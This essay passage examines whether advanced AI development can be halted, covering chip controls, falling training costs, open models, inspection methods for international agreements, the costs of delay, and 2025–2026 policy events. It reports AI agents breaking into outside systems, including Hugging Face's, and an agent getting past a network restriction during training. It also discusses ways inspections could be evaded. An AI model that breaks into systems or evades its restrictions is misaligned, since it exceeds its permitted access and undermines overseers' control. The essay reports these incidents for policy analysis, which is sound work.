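For now, the supply of chips limits how many organisations can develop advanced AI. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and it depends on machines made only by ASML, a Dutch company. A few governments acting together could therefore limit how many of these chips exist and who gets them. The United States already tries to limit China's share. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations can rent.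 But such controls also encourage the targeted country to make its own chips. According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own supply chain. He thinks China is many years behind. If it catches up, the United States and its allies will no longer control the supply.

Control over new chips would also do little to prevent a software intelligence explosion, which by definition doesn't need them. To stop one, a government would have to know what companies were doing with the chips they already had.

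Falling costs will make any restriction harder to maintain. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today and better methods cut the cost of the same result to a third each year. That result would cost about $4 million after five years and $17,000 after ten. An effective halt would slow this decline, because fewer people would be looking for better methods. But even if costs fell by a factor of only 1.5 each year, the same result would cost about $17 million after ten years. Costs for small developers may also fall more slowly than the average, since Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the gain in efficiency appears only at large scale. Still, the trend is consistent with Bostrom's expectation that a neglected technology becomes easier to develop until a small group can manage it.

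A fixed limit on the number of operations used in training would get weaker every year as training methods improved. If methods improved threefold annually, a model trained just under the limit in 2029 could match one that would have needed 27 times as much computation in 2026. A government could lower the limit to compensate, but it would eventually have to inspect universities, small companies, and perhaps ordinary people's computers.

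Open models make a halt harder because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. If a halt began today, people would still have the models already released and could keep improving them with better tools and cheap additional training. Chan and colleagues estimate that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a government probably wouldn't have long to act after a dangerous ability first appeared. But downloading a model doesn't provide the chips to train a much better one, so open models are a greater obstacle to controlling present abilities than to preventing superintelligence.

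### How inspectors could check an agreement

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper without formal peer review, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how countries could check whether others were following rules on AI. They interviewed 18 experts and considered only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which includes developing leading models but excludes most other computing.

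An inspector would have to establish four things:

1. The declared models and their outputs came from the computations that the developer reported.
2. Those models, their data and their code have the properties that the rules require.
3. The developer has accounted for everything its known data centres did.
4. There are no secret data centres or large hidden collections of chips.

A developer that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these is hardest to check, so the whole system is about as good as its weakest part. Perfect records of every known data centre would not reveal one that a country had hidden inside a mountain.

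Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do. Devices on the cables between chips could intercept data and compare it with the declared work. Sensors could check, for example, whether electricity use matches the declared work. If a company declares work that should keep its chips 70 percent busy but its electricity use is consistent with 95 percent, inspectors would know that the declaration was incomplete. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and espionage.

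The methods that rely on people could start soonest because they need little new technology. Suppose 500 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is over 99 percent, compared with 18 percent if only 20 people know. But the assumption of independence can be misleading. Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet weapons programme, yet it remained largely secret for years because the state chose them carefully and they feared punishment. Automation would also make whistleblowing less reliable, since a project run mostly by AI systems would have few human witnesses.

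The technical methods don't depend on anyone's courage, but most of them aren't ready. Baker and colleagues expect people to be able to get around them until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. For instance, researchers have to build sensors that the inspected country can't tamper with and find ways to detect data designed to disguise a forbidden training run. The devices also mustn't reveal trade secrets or military plans, or countries won't accept them. Encouragingly, Baker and colleagues found a plausible approach to every problem they identified, but these approaches don't yet amount to a working system.

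Even imperfect inspections could change the outcome of the race. Suppose they catch 80 percent of violations early enough for the other developer to resume work without falling behind. In the game with the shared risk, the average payoff for a developer that secretly races while its rival pauses falls from 2 to 0.4, and the rival's rises from −1 to −0.2. Pausing is then the better choice for a developer that is at least 8 percent confident its rival will comply. Without inspections, it would have to be just over 50 percent confident.

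Inspections could also help if developers don't believe in the danger. In the original game, secretly racing against a developer that pauses would have an average payoff of 2.4 (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2), which is less than the 3 from a mutual pause. Pausing would be better for anyone more than 25 percent confident that the rival will pause. Inspections are a more promising answer to Vinge than the hope that everyone will become equally frightened, but they depend on catching violations early, because discovering a secret project a year after an intelligence explosion began would be almost useless.

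Even with inspections, somebody has to write rules that prevent the danger, which a limit on training computation might not do, and somebody has to stop countries that break them. Baker and colleagues mostly leave enforcement aside, as nuclear inspectors do when they report a violation and let governments decide how to respond.

### Delay, conditional halt and permanent prohibition

"Stopping AI" can mean a delay, a conditional halt or a permanent ban of certain systems, and these differ greatly in difficulty. A delay slows progress, for instance by making chips scarce or moving researchers to other work. A conditional halt forbids certain systems only until people know how to make them safe.

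Grace considers both slowing development in general and halting it until there is strong confidence in a system's safety. She criticises the assumption that a halt is pointless unless it lasts forever. Ten extra years could make a large difference if safety researchers used them well, even though the delay wouldn't make the technological completion conjecture false.

A permanent prohibition is much harder to maintain than a conditional halt because it must never fail. If it had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. With the same annual risk, a conditional halt that needed to last 30 years would have a 74 percent chance of lasting that long. A conditional halt could also fail if the condition for ending it were so vague that companies could declare it satisfied whenever they liked.

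It is plausible that someone will eventually build superintelligence if it is possible and civilisation lasts for thousands of years. This weak version of the unconditional claim gives hardly any support to the strong version, that nobody can prevent superintelligence in the next twenty years.

### The costs of delay

If superintelligence turned out well, many people would die during a delay whom it could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. On the very optimistic assumption that a safe superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 300 million more deaths, equal to nearly 4 percent of the people now alive. For someone who cares only about present people, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about four percentage points. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept the delay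 for a much smaller reduction, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

Excessive caution has done serious harm before. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s until the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Nobody knows whether the trials would have produced a working vaccine, but the ban made one much less likely. A halt limited to the most capable systems would do less harm than a halt to all AI research, because companies could still use existing AI to look for drugs.

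A badly designed delay could also increase the danger. If the supply of chips doubled each year while a two-year halt prevented large training runs, the first run afterwards could be four times as large as the last one before it. The jump in ability might be harder to manage than two smaller ones. Limiting chip production would reduce this problem. The most cautious developers might also be the only ones to obey a halt, which would let less cautious ones take the lead.

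Grace mentions two more objections, that safety research may be most useful just before dangerous systems arrive and that advanced AI could reduce other threats to humanity. Neither seems decisive. Researchers can't test a method on systems that don't exist yet, but this is a reason to stop shortly before building dangerous systems rather than a reason to build them. The second objection depends on how likely the other threats are to happen during a delay. If the chance of extinction from all other causes is one in 10,000 per year, a ten-year delay matters little, because the total over ten years is about 0.1 percent.

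### What companies and governments did in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. The proposal therefore has serious scientific support, but the statement does not oblige any company to stop.

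Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The race game predicts this choice for a developer that expects the others to carry on. The unwillingness of a company known for its emphasis on safety to stop alone is good evidence for Vinge's view of unilateral restraint.

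Events that summer were evidence against a stronger version of his view. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after finding that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. In September, after an OpenAI agent got past a network restriction during training, the company announced a wider pause on work in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October.

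The companies lost time and probably money during these pauses while their rivals kept working, so companies can sometimes pause despite competition. But the pauses were partial responses to specific failures, and a company has selfish reasons to stop using agents that might break into someone else's computers. Halting all progress towards superintelligence would require a much greater sacrifice, and no company has offered to make it.

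Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down. Evaluators could help companies trust each other, but they would not slow anyone down unless the companies also agreed on what to do with the results.

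Later that month, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI in general. According to the Associated Press, the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that decided to race could ignore it.

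Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, also agreed in September to create a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two countries to use it to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command of them.

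The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should always be involved in any major military operation. That could prevent some disasters, but it doesn't restrict the development of more capable AI. Bessent also said that American companies needed to keep their lead over China. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the meeting left unresolved.

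On the day of the meeting, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He has often warned that international rules could hold the country back in its race with China. Xi had said in the summer that AI should always be under human control and called for more laws, monitoring and emergency systems.

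Xi gave up nothing by saying this, and he has not publicly offered to limit China's own development of AI. But his words make it harder to argue that the United States can't slow down because China would never agree to do the same. Grace argued in 2022 that if only fear of China kept the United States from limiting AI, China could propose a mutual slowdown and the United States would go along. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint test of inspection methods at one data centre in each country would be a small step, but would give both governments better evidence about whether they could trust a larger agreement.
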